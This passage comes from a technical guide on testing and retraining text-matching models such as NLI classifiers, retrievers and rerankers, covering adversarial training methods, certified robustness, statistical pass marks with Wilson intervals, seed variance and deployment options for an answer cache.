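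The test with numbers had the third outcome. ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples, but its accuracy on MNLI fell substantially. It is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples, and Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules solve most of the test:

| Where "more than" or "less than" appears | Answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| In neither text | Contradiction | 1,235 of 1,235 |
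| In the hypothesis | Neutral | 2,532 of 2,664 |
| Only in the premise | Entailment | 2,466 of 3,697 |

Together the rules get 6,233 of the 7,596 pairs right, or 82%. They would do badly on MNLI, which probably explains the loss there.

The third outcome also occurs in newer models. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), a large RoBERTa model judged statements about tables. Training it on 100 to 300 altered examples improved its results on altered test sets but worsened them on the original ones.

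Inoculation also needs adversarial examples with a reasonable balance of labels. All the antonym pairs in the stress tests are contradictions, so a model could close the performance gap on them by always answering "contradiction". We found no inoculation results on these tests for models from 2025 or 2026.

### Checking that the model learned more than the test

Even if retraining closes the gap between the original and adversarial test sets, the model may have learned only the new dataset. To check for this, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) varied the training and test examples separately in *Diversify Your Datasets*. They turned MNLI sentences into templates, such as "The union has more than 4 thousand members in Canada", and had crowd workers fill the slots with new phrases before a program changed the numbers. "More than 3 thousand" follows from the example, while "more than 5 thousand"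 is neutral.

BERT did not apply what it had learned about one range of numbers to others. Rozen and colleagues found a similar problem with pairs like "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". BERT handled this rewording reliably in complex sentences only after training on many of them. An ordinary inoculation test, which takes its training and test pairs from the same source, could have missed both weaknesses.

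A team can run the same check by holding back one range or sentence type from training. For example, it can train a medical matcher on doses below 100 mg and test it on doses above 500 mg.

### Adding examples with altered syntax

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, asked why BERT fails on HANS. Pretraining might not have taught BERT the necessary grammar, or BERT might represent the grammar but have seen too few examples in MNLI to learn to use it for inference. In the second case, training on a few examples of one construction should also help with others.

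"Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics" created new training pairs by swapping the subject and object in sentences from MNLI. In one pair, the premise is "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", the hypothesis is "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and the label is non-entailment. The paper added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to about 297,000 MNLI pairs and trained BERT on the mixture. Some labels were wrong, since "The buyer met the seller" does entail "The seller met the buyer", but accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%.

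Adding 1,215 pairs raised accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS from 28% to 73%. On plain subject-object swaps, 405 pairs were enough to raise accuracy from 19% to 100%. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words did not reliably improve accuracy.

The next table covers constructions that were not in the added data. It gives the shares of valid and invalid inferences that BERT accepted before and after training with 1,215 pairs.

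| Construction | Valid, before → after (%) | Invalid, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | 100 → 86 | 59 → 11 |
| Relative clauses | 99 → 89 | 67 → 17 |
| Two people joined by "and" | 83 → 66 | 55 → 19 |
| Passives | 100 → 67 | 99 → 87 |

The first three rows support the idea that BERT had already learned some of the grammar. It rejected far more invalid inferences, although it also rejected more valid ones.

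Retraining partly reversed BERT's old bias on passives. It now accepted 87% of the invalid inferences but only 67% of the valid ones. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT's knowledge of passives may be weak, but the added examples could also be responsible. In every added example, two nouns trade places and the correct answer is non-entailment, so BERT could have learned to reject any swap of nouns. That would explain both kinds of error, because the nouns trade places in the valid inference from "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors", but not in the invalid inference to "The authors supported the tourists".

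Adding examples in which the nouns swap places but the meaning stays the same should counteract this. Min and colleagues tried 405 examples that mixed swaps with passives, some of them entailments. BERT then rejected 64% of the invalid lexical overlap inferences and still accepted 92% of the valid ones. These average 78%, compared with 75% for 1,215 swaps alone and 62% without added data.

Neither set improved accuracy much on the HANS pairs that test the other two heuristics. With 1,215 swaps, accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose only from 5% to 23% for subsequences and from 13% to 18% for constituents.

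### Penalties for inconsistent answers

Some errors can be detected without labels because two of the model's answers can't both be right. If one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, counted how often three models broke this rule on SNLI training pairs. Swapping the sentences in pairs that a model had classified as contradictions changed its answer in 9.8% of cases for ESIM, 16.7% for Decomposable Attention and 46.2% for an older recurrent network. The recurrent network also failed to predict that a sentence entails itself in 23.8% of cases.

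They turned such rules into a training penalty. For contradiction, the penalty is

$$\max\big(0,\; p(\text{contradiction} \mid a,b) - p(\text{contradiction} \mid b,a)\big).$$

If the model gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.2 in the other, the penalty is 0.7. Other rules cover the remaining labels. For example, if $a$ entails $b$ and $b$ entails $c$, then $a$ entails $c$.

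During training, a program edits sentences to find those with the largest penalties, while a language model filters out implausible ones. Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus a weighted penalty. To test the result, Minervini and Riedel took the 100 SNLI test pairs on which each model was most inconsistent, added their swapped versions and labelled the swapped versions by hand. The table shows accuracy before and after training with the penalty.

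| Model | SNLI (%) | The model's own inconsistent pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 86.3 → 86.4 | 47.4 → 83.3 |
| ESIM | 87.3 → 87.6 | 52.1 → 78.1 |
| Recurrent network | 81.0 → 81.1 | 51.5 → 92.5 |

The improvement carried over to other models' failures. On the pairs chosen for ESIM, Decomposable Attention rose from 55.7% to about 71%. But all these pairs come from the same rules as the penalty, so they don't show whether the training helps with other weaknesses.

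Consistent predictions can still be wrong. A model that labels every pair of identical sentences "entailment" and every other pair "neutral" satisfies all the rules. The penalty therefore works only alongside training on labelled pairs.

In paraphrase identification, the order of the two texts should never matter, so a team can use the same kind of penalty for a cross-encoder. The penalty would be pointless for an embedding model that processes both texts in the same way, because the cosine similarity of the two embeddings is the same in either order.

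### Certified training against word substitution

Extra examples can't cover every combination of synonyms in a text. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) instead calculated a worst case over all of them. Each word has a list of up to eight permitted substitutes. The method finds the lowest and highest value that each coordinate of the word's vector takes across the list, then works out the lowest and highest value each later step of the model could produce. For example, if $x$ lies between 0.2 and 0.5 and $y$ between 0.1 and 0.4, then $2x - y$ lies between 0 and 0.9.

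The last step gives an upper bound on the loss for every permitted combination. If the correct label wins even in this worst case, no permitted substitution can change the answer. The bound is cautious because the ranges include combinations of values that no real word has. Training minimises

$$(1 - \kappa)\,L + \kappa\,L_{\max},$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss, $L_{\max}$ is the upper bound and $\kappa$ sets the balance between them. Each pass through the data takes two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

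The table shows SNLI results for a simple model that adds up each sentence's word vectors. The first column gives its accuracy under a genetic attack like the one by Alzantot and colleagues, and the second gives the share of pairs with a guaranteed correct answer. The accuracy against the worst permitted substitutions lies between the two.

| Training | Under attack (%) | Guaranteed (%) |
|---|---|---|
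| Ordinary | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| With random substitutions added | 68.5 | 7.7 |
| Certified | 75.0 | 72.7 |

Random substitutions gave most of the practical benefit here, probably because SNLI hypotheses are short. On long film reviews, the best model trained with random substitutions scored 35.2% under attack, compared with 75.0% for the best certified model. But certified training lowered the SNLI model's accuracy on unedited pairs from 83% to 79%.

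The guarantee covers only replacing words in the hypothesis with listed substitutes. It doesn't cover changes to the premise or inserted and deleted words, so AdvExpander's added modifiers could still defeat a certified model. It also assumes that every listed substitute keeps the correct label. If a substitute changes the label, as replacing "runner" with "racer" can, the guaranteed answer is wrong.

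Larger models are also harder to certify. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that this method gives no usable guarantee for BERT, because the ranges grow too wide as they pass through its many layers. The paper's own method does better, but its main results are for single reviews. No certified results were found for text matching with models from 2025 or 2026.

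### Encoders trained on negation and hedging

An embedding model that gives high similarity scores to sentences with opposite meanings needs training that changes its vectors. Truong and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write four negated and two hedged versions of each of 31,000 sentences. A hedged version adds a word such as "probably". Each training example combines an original sentence with one of its hedged versions and one of its negated versions, which gives $31{,}000 \times 2 \times 4 = 248{,}000$ examples. Training moves the hedged version's vector closer to the original's and the negated version's further away.

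After this training, the similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while the score for "There is no doubt that global warming is real" rose from 0.78 to 0.85, so a cut-off can now separate the paraphrase from the contradiction. On the negation benchmark NevIR, MPNet improved from 8.1% to 40.6%.

The drop in search performance is easy to miss in an overall average. Across 56 general datasets, the average score fell only from 58.8 to 57.1, but the average for search fell from 43.1 to 35.8. On a smaller selection of datasets, training with negated sentences alone lowered the search score even more, from 48.5 to 30.9. Training with hedged sentences alone left it almost unchanged at 48.8 but raised the NevIR result only to 9.8%. So the negated sentences improved the handling of negation but also caused most of the harm.

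Truong and colleagues also tested NegMPNet, an earlier version of MPNet that other researchers had trained on negation. On a benchmark called Cannot, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference scores, compared with 0.35 for MPNet, but its training data included that benchmark's training set. On NevIR, it got 18.1% right, which is worse than guessing.

Retraining can have similar side effects in language models. Training Llama 3 8B on the same kind of data raised its score on NevIR from 74.0% to 78.1% but lowered its score on school maths problems from 75.4% to 67.1%. Most of the new maths errors were miscalculations. A team might accept this in a matcher for travel questions, but if the matcher compares doses or prices, the team should carefully test how it handles numbers.

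### Training retrievers and rerankers against several attacks

All the repairs so far target one kind of weakness. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested whether training against one attack protects a model from others. Their retriever, an embedding model based on BERT, searched 8.8 million passages. Their reranker, a cross-encoder built on a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, reordered the top 100.

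Three attacks edited an irrelevant passage until it ranked first or they reached 512 steps. One made random changes to letters and words. Another, HotFlip, used the model's gradients to choose replacements. The third used a separate language model to suggest replacements that fit the context. The other two attacks inserted text. One put an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeded if the score rose. The other put the query into an irrelevant passage and succeeded if the passage ranked first.

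There were five kinds of training:

- **Random edits, HotFlip and insertion.** The program makes a single change to a passage $x$ to get $x'$. It adds a penalty proportional to $\max(0, s(x') - s(x))^2$, where $s$ is the model's score, so the edited passage shouldn't outscore the original. A passage with the query inserted shouldn't outscore a relevant passage.
- **Shifted vectors.** The program moves the word vectors slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, and the model trains on the result. The technique is known as projected gradient descent, or PGD.
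- **Paraphrasing.** The model learns to give a passage and its paraphrase similar scores.

A combined version used everything except paraphrasing. The tables show the results at medium training strength. For the three editing attacks, they show the average number of steps to success (higher is better), counting a failed attack as 512. For the two insertion attacks, they show success rates (lower is better). The last column shows average ranking quality on ordinary queries, from 0 to 100.

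Retriever:

| Training | Random edits | HotFlip | Language-model edits | Sentence inserted (%) | Query inserted (%) | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 62.7 | 16.2 | 33.9 | 31.2 | 4.31 | 57.0 |
| Random edits | 161 | 20.3 | 38.5 | 29.5 | 3.48 | 57.4 |
| HotFlip | 66.4 | 18.4 | 35.2 | 30.2 | 3.74 | 56.8 |
| Shifted vectors | 80.2 | 17.4 | 36.2 | 28.2 | 3.99 | 58.1 |
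| Insertion | 63.8 | 16.0 | 33.9 | 10.2 | 1.70 | 57.0 |
| Paraphrasing | 62.0 | 16.1 | 34.1 | 29.6 | 3.88 | 57.3 |
| Combined | 163 | 24.2 | 44.0 | 10.4 | 1.28 | 57.7 |

Reranker:

| Training | Random edits | HotFlip | Language-model edits | Sentence inserted (%) | Query inserted (%) | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 122 | 61.8 | 87.6 | 21.1 | 3.08 | 61.5 |
| Random edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0 | 3.05 | 62.1 |
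| HotFlip | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8 | 2.96 | 61.5 |
| Shifted vectors | 168 | 76.2 | 90.9 | 20.1 | 3.29 | 62.2 |
| Insertion | 112 | 52.4 | 82.5 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 61.9 |
| Paraphrasing | 114 | 55.4 | 87.5 | 21.1 | 2.57 | 62.3 |
| Combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 62.4 |

Protection against one kind of edit carried over to others. Training the reranker on random edits also made HotFlip and language-model edits harder. But it didn't help against inserted sentences, whose success rate rose from 21.1% to 23.0%, and stronger training made this worse. Training on inserted sentences nearly eliminated successful insertions in the reranker but made all three editing attacks slightly easier. On models that score chatbot answers, however, insertion training also slowed the editing attacks.

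Combining the training methods protected each model almost as well as specialised training did. For the reranker, HotFlip training alone still gave better protection against HotFlip, at 178 steps compared with 151. Combined training also slightly improved ordinary ranking quality, by 0.7 points for the retriever and 0.9 for the reranker.

None of this training stopped a persistent attacker. HotFlip and language-model edits still succeeded against the combined retriever every time, and random edits succeeded 93.5% of the time. Against the combined reranker, the three attacks succeeded between 80.8% and 94.5% of the time. The training did make attacks slower, which matters most when an attacker can submit only a limited number of texts.

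All five attacks are meant to raise a score, so the results don't show whether the training prevents missed matches. The attacks also don't include edits that reverse a passage's meaning, such as changing "increased" to "reduced".

Training data may explain why these results differ from those of HedgeMPNet, the negation-trained MPNet, which lost search quality. Tamber and colleagues kept the ordinary ranking examples and added penalties, while Truong and colleagues continued training on negated and hedged sentences alone. Min and colleagues also mixed their examples into the ordinary data, and their model kept its original accuracy. Mixing is a sensible default, though it may not always work.

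### Retesting on pairs by other authors

A retrained matcher should be tested on at least some pairs from people who neither wrote nor saw the new training examples. The formula that Frias fitted to one set of pairs failed on separately written ones, and a retrained model can fail in the same way.

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses a suitable mix of tests for models trained on SNLI or MNLI. Three of its six test sets, PAWS, HANS and ANLI, are adversarial. The others are SciTail (built from science exam questions), WNLI (which tests what a pronoun refers to) and RTE (a general entailment dataset). A team can use public sets like these as a first check, then add pairs from its own domain.

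Suppose a travel company has retrained its matcher to reject flights in the opposite direction. It could retest the old and new versions on these pairs:

| Retest pairs | What a drop or low score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Ordinary questions from its traffic | The retraining damaged normal performance |
| Opposite directions, written by someone else | The model learned the first writer's phrasing |
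| Reordered questions that still match | The model now rejects any change of order |
| Changed dates, negations and added details | The retraining created or worsened another weakness |
| Misspellings and inserted sentences | Protection doesn't extend to other kinds of edit |

The company should report these results separately, because a large gain on opposite directions could hide a loss on reordered questions that match. If it changes the training after seeing the results, the next retest needs new pairs, because the old ones have influenced the new model.

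## Deciding whether the matcher is fit for use

After the final retest, the team has an error rate for each kind of pair and has to decide whether those rates are low enough. It should write down the acceptable rates before it sees any results, because a team that has spent months on a matcher and then measures 4% false matches can usually find reasons to accept 4%.

### Setting the pass marks

A pass mark is the highest error rate at which the team would still deploy the matcher. It should depend on how much harm the errors do. Suppose a company wants to put a shared answer cache in front of its customer service chatbot. The cache will make a million comparisons a day. In about 2% of them, or 20,000, the two questions differ in a number and need different answers. If the company can tolerate 400 wrong answers a day from such pairs, the pass mark for these pairs is $400/20{,}000 = 2\%$.

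Missed matches need their own pass mark. When a cache misses a match, the company only pays to generate a new answer, so it might let the matcher miss 20% of matches. With a single pass mark for accuracy, a matcher could pass despite making too many dangerous errors because it made few minor ones.

Each category also needs its own pass mark and enough pairs to test it. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against treating a large benchmark as a single sample when it consists of small, dissimilar parts. If a thousand pairs are split evenly among ten categories, only about 100 of them test a given category, such as changed numbers.

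The team then has to test the exact system that will run, including its cut-off, its prompt and any step that cleans up the text first. If a prompted model chooses its words partly at random, the team needs to run the test set more than once. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), changing only the random seed sometimes let a small reasoning model match or beat a larger one, and over 70% of the results became stable only after more than eight repetitions. Those tests didn't involve text matching, but a team can easily repeat its own test to see how much the result varies.

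Part of the test set should stay unseen until the final decision. Suppose a matcher's true error rate is exactly at the limit, and it has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the team tries ten such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

The version of a matcher that scores best on validation data may be no better than the rest. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs of BERT-base on MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs from the news. The 15% of runs that scored highest on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set.

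### How much 200 pairs can tell

Suppose the cache accepts 12 of 200 valid number-change pairs. The measured false match rate is 6%, but another 200 pairs would probably give a slightly different figure. The usual 95% interval, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, runs from 2.7% to 9.3%. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that such intervals are too narrow for small test sets. If the test finds no errors, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the false match rate is known to be exactly 0%.

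They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of pairs and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 12 errors in 200 pairs, it runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%. The table adds three more invented results for the same cache.

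| Category | Error | Pass mark | Errors in 200 pairs | 95% Wilson interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | False match | 2% | 12 | 3.5–10.2% | Fail |
| Negation | False match | 2% | 0 | 0–1.9% | Pass |
| Places swapped | False match | 2% | 2 | 0.3–3.6% | Undecided |
| Reworded question | Missed match | 20% | 22 | 7.4–16.1% | Pass |

The result for swapped places is undecided because the measured error rate of 1% is below the mark but the interval extends above it. If the team tested another 400 pairs and found two more errors, the upper end would fall to 1.7%. The team should decide in advance how many pairs to add when a result is undecided, because adding a few at a time until the matcher passes makes it more likely to pass by luck.

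The cache made no errors on the 200 negation pairs, but it could still confuse a question with its negation about 1.5% of the time. At that rate, the chance of seeing no errors in 200 pairs would be $0.985^{200} \approx 5\%$. (The Wilson interval extends to 1.9% because it leaves 2.5% on each side instead of 5% on one.) By the same reasoning, a team needs about 300 pairs without an error to rule out a rate of 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%.

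Requiring a perfect score on 300 pairs would also reject many good matchers. A matcher with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, would pass only about 22% of the time. A larger test that permits a few errors would reject fewer of them, if the team can label that many pairs.

These intervals assume that every pair is a separate piece of evidence. If the team wrote four number changes for each of 50 questions, a matcher that fails on one version of a question will probably fail on others. With $m$ pairs per question and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the test is worth only

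$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent pairs. For a correlation of 0.5, the 200 pairs count as 80, and the interval around 6% widens to between 2.5% and 13.5%. Repeated answers from a prompted model cause the same problem. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, allowing for repeated answers to the same item can more than triple the standard error.

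### From test failures to errors in use

To estimate how many errors users will meet, the team multiplies the error rate in each category by how often that category occurs:

$$E = N\sum_k w_k r_k,$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $r_k$ is the error rate in category $k$ and $w_k$ is again that category's share of the traffic. For changed numbers, this gives

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.06 = 1{,}200$$

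false matches a day, or roughly 700 to 2,000 using the Wilson interval. Even a test without a single error would leave room for about 300 a day, because 1.5% of 20,000 is 300.

The 2% is usually an estimate too. If it comes from reading 1,000 random comparisons and finding 20 of this kind, the range widens to roughly 600 to 2,400. It also helps to compare the errors with the number of stored answers the cache returns, because users see those answers. If the cache returns 50,000 a day, 1,200 false matches would make up 2.4% of those answers.

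This calculation works only if the test pairs resemble the number-change pairs in real traffic. Pairs from an automatic search don't, because the search keeps only pairs on which the matcher fails. Suppose a search tries 60 valid edits per pair and finds exactly one failing edit for 9% of the pairs. The attack success rate is 9%, but a randomly chosen edit fails only $0.09/60 = 0.15\%$ of the time. To estimate the error rate in use from that 0.15%, the team would also have to know how often users write each of those edits. A larger search budget would raise the 9% without changing the error rate for users.

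Handwritten pairs have a milder version of the problem, because writers tend to choose cases they expect to be hard. The simplest solution is to take a random sample of logged pairs that differ in a number, label them and measure the error rate. The adversarial pairs are still useful for choosing which categories to sample. This method can't estimate how often an attacker will cause errors.

### Why every retrained version needs its own test

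A passing result applies only to the trained copy that was tested. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times and tested every copy on MNLI and HANS. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer. The table shows accuracy in percent. Its HANS rows cover pairs with high lexical overlap and no entailment.

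| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 |
| HANS, all of these pairs | 5 | 55 | 28 |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| HANS, prepositional phrases | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| HANS, passives | 0 | 4 | 1 |

A team that looked only at MNLI scores would consider these copies interchangeable, but one rejects two-thirds of the invalid subject-object swaps and another rejects none. Some weaknesses don't depend on chance, since every copy failed on the passives.

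The variation also makes it hard to tell whether a repair worked. The standard deviation on all of these HANS pairs was 12 points, so the difference between two runs on the same data has a standard deviation of about $12\sqrt{2} \approx 17$ points. A gain of 15 points after one retraining could easily be due to chance. To judge new training data, a team should train several copies with it and several without.

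Question matching shows a similar pattern. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, trained BERT on QQP with different random seeds and found that the copies fell into distinct clusters. Averaging the weights of two copies from the same cluster gave a working model, while averaging across clusters raised the error on ordinary QQP pairs. A copy's cluster also predicted how well it did on the Quora part of PAWS. Copies deep inside the weaker cluster became more entrenched as training continued, so a team with a bad copy should retrain with another seed instead of training for longer.

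Retraining a matcher can change its individual answers even when its accuracy stays the same. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained a large RoBERTa model on QQP five times. Accuracy averaged 92.0% and barely varied, but any two copies disagreed on about 4% of the pairs. Because QQP has only two labels, exactly one copy is right whenever they disagree. Replacing one copy with another of equal accuracy would therefore correct the answers to about 2% of the pairs and introduce errors on another 2%.

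These results all come from older models. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023) reports that the performance of OPT, a family of language models from Meta, varied considerably on unfamiliar data between seeds and even during a single training run. We found no comparable experiment on matchers built from 2025 or 2026 models. Until there is one, it is safest to rerun the whole test, with some new pairs, on every retrained copy. A team that uses a hosted model should do the same when the provider changes the version.

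### The claim that robustness comes with accuracy

Much of this testing would be unnecessary if a sufficiently accurate model were also robust. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue roughly this in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They hold that a model that has mastered a task also answers consistently when the input changes form. They conclude that researchers can spend less effort measuring robustness, and that models are already reliable enough to deploy on older, easier tasks.

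Researchers tested nine open-weight models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science questions. They ran each example in 24 configurations, combining two prompt wordings, two numbers of worked examples, two temperature settings (which control randomness) and three levels of noise, such as tabs in place of spaces. An example counted as robust only if the model gave the same answer all 24 times. Across models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On film reviews, all models had accuracy between 95% and 97%, but they gave the same answer every time for 81% to 94% of the reviews.

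Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare this with a model whose errors fall at random. At 97% accuracy, such a model would be right in all 24 configurations only $0.97^{24} \approx 48\%$ of the time. The real models did much better, but a model that got the same hard reviews wrong every time would also beat this baseline.

For matching, the results indicate only that a prompted model that does very well on a task probably won't do much worse when given a reworded instruction or stray characters. None of the six datasets tests paraphrase identification or NLI. The closest is BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage. Two models with nearly equal accuracy on BoolQ had 78% and 56% robustness.

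The configurations also never changed the correct answer, so the study covers oversensitivity but not overstability. The paper says its conclusions may not extend to strong adversarial attacks or to edits that change the meaning. Accuracy has been a poor guide to performance on such edits, at least for older models, as the 100 BERT copies show.

High accuracy can also come from shortcuts in a benchmark. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis recommend reporting robustness on NLI benchmarks together with a hypothesis-only analysis and, where possible, results on pairs written after the model's training data was collected. If the matcher is highly accurate on new pairs, a team could reasonably test less for sensitivity to prompt wording, but it would still need its label-changing pairs.

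### Options short of rejection

The hypothetical cache fails on changed numbers but passes on negation and rewording, so the company doesn't have to abandon it. The cheapest option is to narrow its use. A few lines of code can detect that two questions contain different numbers and send the new question to the chatbot instead. This also rejects true matches such as "2 hours" and "120 minutes", but in a cache the only harm is the cost of an extra chatbot call. Software can reliably recognise a changed number, but swapped roles and weakened obligations are much harder to detect, so a rule meant to exclude them may miss many.

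A second model could check the doubtful pairs, but it helps only where its errors differ from the first model's. Two of McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies agreed on 93.1% of MNLI pairs on average, although each was wrong on about 16%. At least

$$\frac{16 + 16 - 6.9}{2} \approx 12.5\%$$

of the pairs must therefore have fooled both, so a second copy would have caught at most about a fifth of the first one's errors. All 100 copies got 526 of the 9,815 pairs wrong, though some of those labels are questionable. A different kind of model should do better, and the company can measure this by running it on the first model's false matches. Twelve are too few for a firm answer. If the second model caught nine of them, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 91%.

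The company also has to decide which pairs count as doubtful and go to the second model. Sending only those with scores near the cut-off would miss some false matches, since BERT's confidence rose when "sameness" replaced "difference" in a question. Sending every accepted pair from the weak categories would catch more.

People can do the same job if the decision can wait. Suppose the cache accepts 3,000 true matches whose numbers differ each day, as well as the 1,200 false ones. At 24 seconds per pair, checking all 4,200 would take 28 hours of work a day, and customers won't wait for a reviewer. Human review better suits a fact-checking team, which handles fewer claims.

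Whichever option the company chooses, it should keep measuring after the launch. Complaints will miss most false matches, so reading a random sample of accepted pairs every week gives a better estimate. To estimate missed matches, the company needs a separate sample of rejected pairs, weighted toward those just below the cut-off because most other rejections are obviously right. It should also track how common each category is. If questions with changed numbers rise from 2% to 4% of the traffic during a sale, the false matches double even though the model hasn't changed. It helps to agree before the launch on the error rate at which the company will switch the cache off, and on who can make that decision.
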